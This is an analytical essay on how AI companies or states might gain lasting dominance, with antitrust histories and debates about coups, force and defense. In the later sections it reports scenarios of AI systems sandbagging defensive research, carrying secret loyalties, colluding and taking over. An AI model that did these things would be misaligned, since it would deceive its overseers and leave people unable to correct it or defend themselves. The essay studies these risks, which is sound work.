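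People disagree about which side was trying to control the other, Anthropic or the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military cannot operate with confidence if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That would be a serious worry if one company supplied every model good enough for the job, but the department had other suppliers and could have ended the contract without calling Anthropic a threat. The government removed Anthropic as a supplier, but nine months after the ultimatum it had not made Anthropic give up either restriction.

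### European and American regulators by late 2026

The EU has some of the most specific powers over leading AI companies. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes a set amount of training computation, which helps the Commission notice in time to act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

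A fine of that size would do little to weaken a dominant company, so the power to remove a model matters more. By late 2026 these powers were a few months old, and there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer or removed a model. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. No lawsuit or settlement from the investigation was public by late 2026. An earlier inquiry, which gives some idea of the usual pace, began in January 2024, when the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. A year later, the agency published a staff report that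 described possible harms to competition but required no changes.

### When company and state are allies

All of this assumes that the government wants to restrain the company. If the two are allies, the same tools can protect the company. The government can give it contracts, keep foreign rivals out, and use licensing or antitrust law against its competitors.

Close ties can also make it harder for others to see what is happening. In September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Meridian to advise the Pentagon on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose companies sell AI and satellite services, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the project broke rules on open meetings and balanced membership. In November, a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records,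 according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The lawsuit is unresolved, and nobody has shown that the project favored its leaders' companies. Trump has also told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*.

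Courts, legislatures, state governments, rival companies and voters can still resist such an alliance, and so can the people whose work it needs. 80,000 Hours observes that large undertakings have always required many workers (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak) and that somebody had to persuade them the work was at least acceptable. If AI did the work, a president and a company would not need to persuade them. Police and soldiers might also refuse an unlawful order, and replacing them with AI would remove that part of the check.

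### When the company is foreign

A leading AI company will be based outside most of the countries that come to depend on it. Those countries can't raid its headquarters, inspect its data centers, or nationalize it, but they can tax its local sales, seize its local assets, refuse to buy from it, or block its service.

A state can make a foreign company comply by blocking its service. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked Musk's social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and refused to obey court orders. The court had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another Musk company, to secure payment of X's fines. X paid the fines, named a legal representative, and was back online in October. Brazilians could live without X for five weeks, but a country whose hospitals ran on a foreign AI system would harm itself by blocking it.

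If a company has no assets in a country for the state to seize, the state can't impose a penalty larger than what the country's market is worth to the company. A company that earns $300 million a year there would rather leave than accept a demand that costs it $400 million a year. But if ten such countries make the same demand together, and the company can satisfy them all with one change to its model, leaving would cost it $3 billion a year and complying would still cost $400 million. This is a large part of why the EU has more leverage than its individual members.

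The company's home government may also retaliate. Canada planned to collect the first payments on June 30, 2025, under a tax on large digital companies, many of them American. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The companies did not have to make any threats themselves. Canada had noticed their power, wanted to act and had a law in place, but access to the American market mattered more to it than the tax.

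## How earlier dominant firms lost their power

A government that can't restrain a dominant company may not need to if the company loses its position anyway. Standard Oil, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft each dominated an important American industry and later lost much of that control. Google still dominates web search, although a court has ruled that it kept its monopoly illegally.

| Firm | Peak share | Source of dominance | What eroded it | Time |
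|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 90–95% of US refining capacity (1880) | Deals with railroads, pipelines, buying up refineries | New oil fields, products and rivals, then the courts | 31 years to fall to 64% |
| AT&T | 90% of US long-distance revenue (1984) | Ownership of local telephone lines, protection by regulators | Courts and regulators opened its network, then mobile phones | 12 years to fall below half, or 27 from the first licensed rival |
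| IBM | Roughly 70% of mainframe computers (around 1970) | Compatible machines, service, customers' switching costs | The personal computer and IBM's own choices | About 20 years |
| Microsoft | Over 95% of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs (late 1990s) | Programs that ran only on Windows | The web and mobile phones | About 20 years, though most PCs still run Windows |
| Google search | Nearly 90% of US queries (2020) | Quality, data from users, paid default placement | Nothing decisive yet | Still dominant in 2026 |

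The shares measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. All five firms also faced major antitrust cases, which makes it hard to separate what the law achieved from what would have happened without it.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870 to refine crude oil, mainly into kerosene for lamps. Historians disagree about how it took over the industry. A Macmillan textbook gives the traditional account, in which railroads paid Rockefeller secret rebates that he used to undercut rivals until they sold out. Citizendium's *Standard Oil Company* describes a bargain that also suited the railroads. Standard guaranteed each railroad an agreed share of the oil freight, which ended their price wars, and the railroads could keep new refiners out.

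Both accounts trace Standard's power to its control of transport, which was easiest while nearly all the oil came from one place. In 1878, about 99 percent of the crude oil for American kerosene came from Pennsylvania, according to *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966). By 1911, the whole Appalachian region produced only 11 percent of American crude. California produced 37 percent, and Standard controlled less than a third of California's output.

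Kerosene also became less important, falling from 86 percent of the value of refined products in 1879 to 27 percent in 1914, by which time cars had made gasoline more valuable. Williamson and colleagues add that Standard responded too slowly to some of these changes, which left room for newcomers. Standard kept about three-quarters of kerosene sales but only 31 percent of fuel oil sales.

Standard Oil's share of refining capacity fell from 82 percent in 1899 to 70 percent in 1906, when the federal government sued the company. The share then fell slightly more slowly, to 64 percent by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered the company's breakup. *Reappraising Standard Oil*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, also stresses that new oil fields and competitors such as Texaco and Gulf had cut Standard's share before the Court ruled.

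But Standard Oil also faced legal pressure in Texas, apart from the federal suit. The historian Joseph Pratt has argued that hostile antitrust enforcement there helped keep Standard from dominating the new Gulf Coast fields. And a firm with 64 percent of an industry is still very powerful, so the breakup may have ended a dominance that would otherwise have lasted many more years.

Standard also grew while its share was falling. American refineries produced about 8.5 times as much in 1909 as around 1879. If Standard's output moved in line with its capacity, it was refining roughly six times as much oil. Rockefeller kept his stake in the 34 companies created by the breakup and became richer as their share prices rose.

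### AT&T

By 1974, AT&T's local companies served about 80 percent of Americans. AT&T also ran the long-distance network and made most of its own equipment. A rival long-distance company could build its own lines between cities, but it still needed AT&T's local lines to reach people's homes.

The government had already settled one antitrust case against AT&T in 1956. The settlement left the company's telephone monopoly intact but made it license all its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) that the free licensing increased later inventions building on those patents by 17 percent, mainly at young and small companies. The gains came outside telecommunications, in industries where AT&T could not shut newcomers out.

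In 1969, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let MCI offer private lines to businesses. When MCI moved into ordinary long-distance calls, the FCC tried to stop it, but the courts overruled the FCC. AT&T still resisted giving rivals good connections to its local lines, and the government sued AT&T in 1974. In 1982, the two sides agreed to separate the local companies from the rest of AT&T, and the split took effect in 1984. The local companies then had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines.

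Crandall and Jackson (2011) report in *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries* that AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90 percent in 1984 to 48 percent in 1996 and 37 percent in 2001. But they doubt that AT&T's breakup was necessary. Canada and the European Union required equal access without breaking up their telephone companies, and long-distance prices there fell faster. They think the FCC could have required equal access much earlier.

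This is a good argument against the breakup but a weaker one against government action, because equal access was a rule that AT&T had resisted. Canada and the EU could also learn from the American experience. The comparison suggests that rivals needed access to the local lines and that the government could provide it in more than one way.

Mobile phones later did more damage to AT&T's long-distance business. In 1998, AT&T's wireless business began charging the same rate for calls anywhere in the country, and its competitors copied the plan. Callers then had little reason to pay separately for long distance. By 2005, two of the former local companies had bought AT&T and MCI, and one of the buyers took the AT&T name. The breakup had weakened the original firm, but a few companies again controlled much of the industry.

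### IBM

In the 1960s, IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that businesses used for payrolls and accounts. The US government sued in January 1969, alleging among other things that IBM hurt rivals by selling hardware, software and support as a package. The trial began in 1975, and the government dropped the case in 1982, calling it "without merit".

By then, technology was undermining IBM's position. If the cost of computing halves every two years as the number of components on a chip doubles, a computer that cost $1 million in 1969 would cost about $30,000 in 1979 and $1,000 in 1989. Small companies such as Apple began selling computers to individuals. The government's lawyers and IBM's expert witnesses were still concerned with mainframes, and the witnesses' 1983 book about the case didn't mention Apple.

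IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. To get it to market quickly, the company bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers could buy the same parts and soon made compatible machines. Microsoft and Intel thus gained control of the design that everyone used. IBM still leads in mainframes, but that no longer gives it control over the computer industry.

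The legal scholar William Kovacic argued in 1999 that the government's antitrust suit against IBM helped competition, even though the government never won it, because it distracted IBM's managers and made them cautious. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its computers, which helped independent software companies. Historians disagree about how much the suit influenced that decision.

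Crandall and Jackson accept that the case may have restrained IBM but don't think it explains the company's decline. IBM's shares did better than the market during the case and fell behind several years after it ended. They also doubt that the remedies the government wanted would have affected the PC. Crandall is generally skeptical of antitrust cases and has since joined a brief supporting Google.

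Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) argue in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* that a dominant firm can have the money, skill and foresight to enter a new market and still fail because its old and new businesses need different things from the same assets. Reputation is one such asset, since IBM can't easily have one reputation for mainframes and another for PCs. A mainframe customer might expect IBM to test every product exhaustively, while a PC buyer might prefer a cheaper machine six months earlier.

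IBM gave its PC division unusual independence, and the division's sales reached $4 billion a year. As a separate business, it would have been the world's third-largest computer company. But conflict with the mainframe divisions led to mistakes, and IBM eventually brought the PC business back under tighter control. In this account, IBM lost the PC standard because it protected its mainframe business, which was still very profitable.

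### Microsoft

Microsoft inherited much of IBM's influence. Most programs ran only on Windows, so people bought Windows to use them, and developers wrote programs for Windows because most people had it. Netscape's web browser threatened this advantage because programs that ran in a browser could work on any computer. Microsoft began including its own browser with Windows and made it hard for computer makers to favor Netscape's.

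The government sued Microsoft in 1998. A judge found that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, and in 2000 he ordered it to split in two. An appeals court upheld the main finding the next year but reversed the breakup order. In 2002, Microsoft agreed to stop certain contract practices and give other companies the technical information they needed to make their software work with Windows.

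Netscape had already lost, but the government was right that the web threatened Windows. People increasingly used email, documents and other software through a browser, and later did much of their computing on phones. By 2017, Android had passed Windows as the most-used operating system for reaching the web. Windows still runs most PCs, but developers can now reach most users without writing for it.

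#### Did the case leave room for Google?

Tim Wu, a law professor, argued in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that the antitrust case against Microsoft made it more cautious and so gave companies like Google a chance to grow. Google had been a company for only about six weeks when the trial began in October 1998. Wu's argument is plausible because about nine in ten people used Microsoft's browser by the early 2000s, and Microsoft could have made Google harder to reach. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that the company lost the market for phone software as a result.

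There are reasons to doubt this account:

- Microsoft doesn't seem to have valued search highly enough at first. It relied on other companies' search technology until it launched its own engine in 2005.
- It then competed hard while the 2002 agreement was still in force. It offered about $45 billion for Yahoo in 2008 and launched Bing in 2009.
- In 2006, Google complained that Microsoft's new browser favored Microsoft's own search engine. The Justice Department did not object to the design.

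Bresnahan and colleagues attribute Microsoft's weakness on the internet mainly to the same kind of internal conflict that hurt IBM. Microsoft put more than 4,000 people into a separate internet group but later merged it into the rest of the company. Windows benefited from programs that worked only on Windows, whereas an internet business usually wants customers on every kind of computer.

Gates also has a reason to prefer his explanation, since it blames the government for Microsoft's failure in phones. The case may well have discouraged Microsoft from blocking Google, but nobody knows whether Microsoft would have tried. Microsoft's late start in search and its internal conflicts are better documented.

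### Google search

New technology does not quickly bring down every dominant firm. Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Microsoft's Bing came second with 6 percent. The web and mobile phones had weakened Windows, but Google did even better on phones than on computers.

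A search engine improves as people use it. If many people who look for a restaurant's opening hours choose the third result, the engine can move it to the top. Better results attract more users, whose searches provide more data and advertising revenue. Google used some of that revenue to buy exclusive default placement. By 2021 it was paying browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year, almost four times as much as all its other search costs combined.

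In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used these agreements to illegally maintain its monopoly. His remedies, announced in September 2025, banned the exclusive agreements but let Google keep paying for non-exclusive default placement. He also required Google to share some data and search results with competitors, including certain AI companies, but let it keep its Chrome browser.

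Both sides appealed. Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government says Google had no right to block its rivals' main route to customers, even if it had the best product. It also wants the appeals court to reconsider a ban on the payments, because Google can use its monopoly profits to outbid rivals.

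Economists are also divided. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) supports Google. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* presents the views of eight economists, legal experts and technologists who want stronger remedies. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

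So far, the remedies have had little chance to work. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the arrangements for sharing data and search results still weren't ready in late October 2026, six years after the government sued. That September, another judge also declined to break up Google in a separate case about advertising technology.

AI assistants may do more to weaken Google than the courts have, since people can ask ChatGPT a question instead of searching. That threat arose without the court case, but the remedies might stop Google from locking out AI rivals before people have tried them. Google makes its own assistant, Gemini, so it could lose its dominance in search and still lead the market that replaces search.

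### How dominance eroded

The four firms that lost control did so over one to three decades. Rivals seldom beat them by making a better version of the same product. IBM and Microsoft kept most of their original markets, but PCs made mainframes less important, and the web and phones made Windows less important. New oil fields and gasoline similarly made Standard Oil's original business less important. AT&T is a partial exception, because rivals took much of its long-distance business once they could use the local lines.

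The law seems to have helped most when it gave newcomers something they couldn't easily get otherwise, such as AT&T's patents or access to its lines. It is harder to show that the law helped when the government spent years trying to reorganize a market that was already changing. But all five firms faced antitrust cases, so their histories don't show how similar firms would have behaved without any threat from the courts. All five are also famous, four of them partly because they declined, and less famous monopolies may have lasted longer.

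A dominant firm's decline did not necessarily spread power widely. IBM lost control of the PC to Microsoft and Intel, and Microsoft later lost influence to Google and Apple. Customers no longer had to rely on the old firm, but many came to depend on a new one.

Owners could also keep their money after losing control of a market. AT&T's shareholders received shares in the local companies, and Microsoft is still one of the world's most valuable companies. An AI company's owners might likewise keep enough wealth to influence politics long after rivals overtook their models.

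### How AI could be different

#### Automated research

None of these firms could automate its own research. An AI company that could do so might find the next important product before anyone else. It could pursue thousands of ideas at once, including many that seemed unlikely to work, so outsiders would have fewer chances to surprise it. It would probably stay dominant for longer as a result, especially if it kept its best models for its own use.

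But IBM and Microsoft both saw the new market, invested heavily in it and had capable engineers, so a lack of researchers wasn't the main reason they failed. If Bresnahan and colleagues are right, an AI company with plenty of automated researchers might still neglect a new product that threatened its old business. Suppose the company earns $100 billion a year from renting out large models, and its researchers invent a small one that customers can run at home for almost nothing. The company would have good reason not to sell the small model, but a rival that made the same discovery and had no rental business to protect could sell it.

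Automated research could erode a dominant firm's power faster if many companies had it. A product that once took ten years to develop might take one, and a small team might do work that used to require a large laboratory. The effect depends on how quickly rivals get systems nearly as good as the leader's.

#### A general substitute for labor

The earlier firms also sold particular products, so customers could move to something else. AI that could do most human work would be much harder to bypass, because whoever developed the next important product would probably use AI to design, make and sell it. The AI company could then earn money from the new industry without having invented the product. This is the strongest reason to think an AI company's dominance could last longer than IBM's or Microsoft's.

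A general substitute for labor would also help the leader's rivals and customers. A hospital could reduce its switching costs by using AI to rewrite its software for another supplier. A startup could use AI in place of engineers it can't afford. AI companies commonly forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, but these terms are hard to enforce, and they don't apply to a rival that uses an open-weight model.

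So far, AI companies' positions have changed faster than those of the five earlier firms. OpenAI, for example, lost nearly half its share of business spending on language models in two years. But that market was still young and growing rapidly, and no company has yet secured a lasting position in it, so the history of established monopolies may be a poor guide to it.

#### The speed of growth

A falling market share would also be less reassuring if AI made the economy grow much faster. AT&T lost about half its share of long-distance revenue in 12 years. Suppose an AI company lost half its share over the same period in a market that doubled every year. The market would be 4,096 times as large at the end, so the company's sales would still have grown to 2,048 times their original level.

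The company's customers would have more alternatives, so it would have less power over them. But it could spend far more on lobbying, factories or research than it could at its peak share. This happened in a milder form to Standard Oil, whose output grew about sixfold while its share fell. Twelve years would also be a long time to wait if the company could use its early lead to change the laws or make governments dependent on it.

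## How much does concentrated power depend on force?

Researchers disagree about whether a country or company leading in AI would have to use force to turn its lead into lasting control. Cheap defense can prevent dominance only if force is necessary.

### Seizing a state from within

Much of the research on concentrated power treats a coup as the main danger. In April 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a government. Until now, coup plotters have needed soldiers, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems drove the tanks and flew the drones, plotters would need only to control those systems.

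80,000 Hours describes three ways they could gain that control:

- The army trains its AI systems to obey a president or an official instead of the law.
- An AI company builds secret loyalties into its systems, which then pass them on to the later systems they help to develop.
- A company or foreign government hacks many military systems at once and disables them or turns them on the state.

Coup plotters might not need many machines, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But mature democracies have almost never had coups, and nobody has yet staged one with AI.

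Cheap defense would help against hackers but not against plotters who already control the army's systems. Finnveden suggests that a government could buy AI for different military units from different companies, so that no single system commanded them all. He worries that the systems might still conspire with one another if they all had goals of their own. He also thinks local police forces with AI are unlikely to be a match for a national army with AI.

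Kokotajlo expects armies to decide the outcome between countries too. He concedes to Buterin that good defenses might stop a sudden knockout, such as an engineered pandemic. But even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still have to beat the leader's military, which in his scenario is a huge force of robots and drones built in both the United States and China.

The two countries' combined economies are about 15 times the size of France's. If all three spent the same share of output on the war, France would have to stop each $1 of attack for less than 7 cents, and for much less once the other two economies had grown. Buterin gives detailed examples about disease, hacking and persuasion, but he says much less about robot armies.

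Kokotajlo also doubts that protective technology can always replace policing. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. If some threats from AI are like murder, somebody has to hold the power to police them. He would like that power to go to an international body that regulates AI development.

### Removing rivals without attacking them

In his other reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo says the leading company could merge with its rivals or drive them out of business with superior products, without using an army. Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to install sensors and air filters that protect people from the strongest. Kokotajlo thinks there may be no independent second-strongest AI to install them.

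A merger could even look patriotic. In the discussion of Davidson's post for Forethought, Kokotajlo imagines American companies pooling their computing power to beat China, with fine print that puts the most advanced company's AI or managers in charge of most of the pool. Competition authorities could block such a merger, but a government afraid of China might encourage it.

The market evidence on concentration is mixed so far, and Kokotajlo's prediction depends on one company pulling much further ahead than any has yet.

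Defenses might also arrive late even if rivals survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked in a comment on Kokotajlo's post why nobody had built an AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. One missing product is weak evidence, but it illustrates that needing a defense doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it in time.

### Whether a six-month lag is fatal

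Kokotajlo thinks a company six months behind would probably be unable to stop the leader, because AI would be speeding up AI development. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects a company would lose more than three months if it took enough care to make its AI trustworthy.

Davidson replied that six months seems fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure would take years, and so would a takeover. He sees this as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project.

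Kokotajlo and Davidson continue the argument under the Forethought post. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as usual. A six-month lead would then equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and foreign engineers without comparable AI could not catch up by copying. Davidson answers that foreign engineers would have AI too. He concedes that a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, so copying could well be too slow at first. But he expects the rapid software gains to run out eventually, after which rivals would have AI about as good as the leader's.

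The outcome then depends on how much the leader can build before its rivals catch up. If factories and robots double in number every *d* months, a leader has

2^(6/d)

times as many as an otherwise equal rival that is six months behind. That is 1.4 times as many if they double every year, 4 times if they double every three months, and 64 times if they double every month. Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, about a year, relies only on existing technology. Doubling every month would take technology that nobody has demonstrated, though Kokotajlo gives more than a 5 percent chance, but less than 50, that superintelligent AI could build microscopic robots within three months. A six-month lag therefore looks survivable at first, and could become fatal if AI found much faster ways to build things.

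Kokotajlo doesn't think a small country with a six-month lead could stay ahead through growth alone. At some point it would have to conquer territory or claim resources in space to keep the rest of the world from eventually catching up. His peaceful route may therefore still lead to the use of force.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without an attack or a dominant leader. As in Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, institutions have less reason to do what people want once AI does the work. When train drivers strike, for example, a city has to negotiate with them, but it could ignore them if AI drove the trains. Kulveit and colleagues argue that existing trends and incentives could bring this about without hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

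Bales has a useful word for the result. He separates three ways in which people could lose power:

- Domination: someone holds illegitimate power over them.
- Incapacitation: they can no longer build good lives for themselves.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

People in a gradually disempowered society might be rich, healthy and free from anyone's orders but still disenfranchised. Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems to be speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while trains still needed drivers, the drivers would keep their bargaining power.

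Cheap defense offers no protection when people lose power without being attacked. But they can lose it without any one company or country gaining it. Britain's landed aristocracy lost much of its power in the nineteenth century, though its estates were largely safe from seizure, as industry created new fortunes, imported grain pushed down rents and more people got the vote. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. The landowners' power passed to many industrialists and millions of voters, so it became less concentrated.

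### How the routes work together

The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most, but the organization explains how power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people know could strengthen one another. Seizing a government or a leading company makes it easier to get rich and to control information. Wealth buys the political influence that a power grab needs, and confused citizens are less able to resist either. A power grab could be an early step toward dominance, or the last step for a group that is already enormously rich.

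The value of cheap defense depends on how the three are related. Suppose each had an independent 10 percent chance of producing dominance by itself. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, and preventing all power grabs by force would reduce it only to 19 percent. If dominance instead required all three, preventing the use of force would eliminate the risk. The truth is probably in between, since a rich company might achieve dominance without a coup but would find it easier with one.

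### Whether lawful dominance is objectionable

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize with Erdil and Besiroglu, considers peaceful accumulation much less worrying than conquest. He thinks AI systems with goals of their own could get what they want by working, owning property and trading. A very capable AI could earn very high wages, so it would have little reason to attempt a violent takeover that might fail. Humans could live on the capital they already own.

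Barnett also gives a reason AI systems might respect human property. Each system would expect newer ones to overtake it, so it would not want to set a precedent for seizing property from those who have been overtaken.

To test people's intuitions, he imagines silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do. If they lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, he sees no more reason to object than if some group of humans did. He thinks anyone who worries about a peaceful takeover should be able to say how it differs morally from this case.

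One critic agreed that such systems could have rights but pointed to the responsibility of the people who create them. If an oracle said that the babies in a nursery would one day be extremely influential, the adults would have reason to raise them with unusual care. The critic also feared that AI systems that had gained control peacefully and lawfully could then lawfully reduce people's rights and later their numbers, until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve.

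Barnett's argument is weaker for a single dominant company or country. In his argument, AI systems protect property law because each expects to need that protection later, but a leader that doesn't expect anyone to overtake it has no such reason. A leader's lawful behavior is also less reassuring if it can change the law.

### What cheap defense does to each route

| Route | What cheap defense prevents | What it leaves in place |
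|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | The leader can't seize others' factories and mines, but they can't seize or bomb the leader's either | The leader can keep growing faster, and others can still refuse to trade with it |
| Dependence | The supplier can't sabotage a customer's backup system or use force to stop it from leaving | A customer without a backup still suffers if the supplier ends the service |
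| Standards | The sponsor can't hack or sabotage people who develop their own version | Users still lose contact with one another if they switch separately |
| Assistants | A personal AI can expose scams and slanted answers | People may not use it, or may get it from the company it should be checking |
| Lawful politics | A company can't physically threaten legislators or stage a coup | Lobbying, donations and dependence on the company's taxes |

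Cheap defense helps most directly against dominance gained through AI assistants, because Buterin's version of it includes tools against manipulation. It helps least against dominance gained through lawful politics, and it could even make dominance through economic growth easier.

### How cheap defense can protect the leader

Kokotajlo thinks a country with a large enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Cheap defense would remove the danger of attack. Other countries might then have no military means of stopping the leader's share of world output from rising.

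Cheap defense may even protect the leader before it protects anyone else. Suppose every country spends the same share of its output on its military. For each defender, the table shows the highest cost of stopping $1 of attack at which that defender is still safe.

| Leader's share of world output | For the leader, against everyone else combined | For a country with 1% of world output, against the leader |
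|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 cents | 10 cents |
| 25% | 33 cents | 4 cents |
| 60% | $1.50 | 1.7 cents |

If the leader has a quarter of world output and stopping $1 of attack costs 20 cents, the leader can defend itself against the rest of the world combined and could still overpower a small country. Small countries could protect themselves by defending one another.

Better defense could also weaken nuclear deterrence, an objection that Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised to Davidson's argument. North Korea's deterrent works because a missile might get through. If the leader in AI could cheaply shoot down every missile, North Korea would lose that protection.

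A leading company faces the danger of expropriation mainly from its own government, whose tools work only if officials can enter a building, freeze an account or switch off a data center. A company that could cheaply keep them out could ignore a tax bill or a breakup order. The French crown faced a similar problem in 1626, when it ordered the demolition of fortresses that weren't needed to defend the frontier, partly because rebellious nobles could hold out in them. A company that resisted the police would break the law and so fail the working test, but it wouldn't have had to attack anybody.

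A technology that protects a town from an army may protect a data center from the police equally well. Buterin wants local authorities and ordinary people to hold the defenses, which would limit this danger.

### Defense bought from the leader

Countries that want cheap defense may have to buy it from the AI leader. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a version of this problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. In *AI 2027*, the best AI systems work together, and all the defensive technologies would come from AI. If one of those technologies threatened the systems' plans, the systems could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. A company with the best AI could do the same to its customers.

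Davidson suggested a way to catch an AI that does this. The developer's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts made their own list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI left out, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicion would lead to action. He compared the test to asking outside experts how OpenAI should keep itself from gaining unaccountable power. He expected OpenAI to be doing none of their ten best ideas, and people to disagree about whether this proved bad intent.

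Finnveden answered that it depends on who is asking. A few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a lot. Kokotajlo accepted that an AI would be in a different position if everyone at its developer distrusted it and wanted the defenses. A single small country buying from a foreign company is more like the nonprofits.

Even honest suppliers create dependence. An air filter keeps working if its maker stops selling to a country, but a system that detects drones or cyberattacks needs constant updates. Ukraine faced a similar dependence in March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. The United States resumed sharing on the day Ukraine accepted a proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine had other reasons to accept, but the pause made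 it harder for Ukraine to defend itself without the United States using any force.

### Refusing, copying and waiting

Buterin's supporters could accept most of these points and still argue that dominance without force is fragile. A conqueror can keep ruling people who want to leave, whereas a leader that never uses force needs customers to renew their contracts, adopters of a standard to accept its next version and legislators to keep voting in its favor. If others are safe from attack, they can refuse the leader's terms, copy its technology and wait for a rival to catch up.

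Davidson's example is ASML, whose machines every advanced chip factory needs. If working with the leading AI company would earn ASML an extra $10 billion a month, and a rival will be able to offer the same help in six months, waiting would cost ASML at most $60 billion. ASML should therefore reject any demand that would cost it more than that, and the leader would have to share its gains or do without ASML.

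Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI could get around ASML. It might steal ASML's data by hacking, buy ASML, bribe employees to leave, or pay ASML's suppliers to work for the AI company instead. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, because ASML keeps important data on machines without an internet connection and in its employees' heads. He expects going to the suppliers would delay the AI company by many months. He finds it more convincing that the AI company might sabotage its rivals for years, so that ASML would have no rival to wait for.

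Hacking and sabotage are attacks, which cheap defense is meant to stop. This supports Buterin's argument, because it suggests that a leader may still need force against someone in a position to refuse. Buying ASML would not be an attack, but the Dutch government could block the sale.

Few others have ASML's bargaining power. If a single insurer refuses an AI system, it loses business to its competitors, while the supplier loses little. North Korea can refuse almost anything the United States asks, but it is very poor and nearly all its trade is with China. Refusal is a better check on the leader when many customers refuse together, or when they have kept enough staff and equipment to manage without the leader.

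Waiting works only if the leader can't use the time to make itself irreplaceable, and copying works only if the copies arrive before they are obsolete. But as long as others can successfully wait or copy, a leader that gives up force has to keep offering them terms they will accept.
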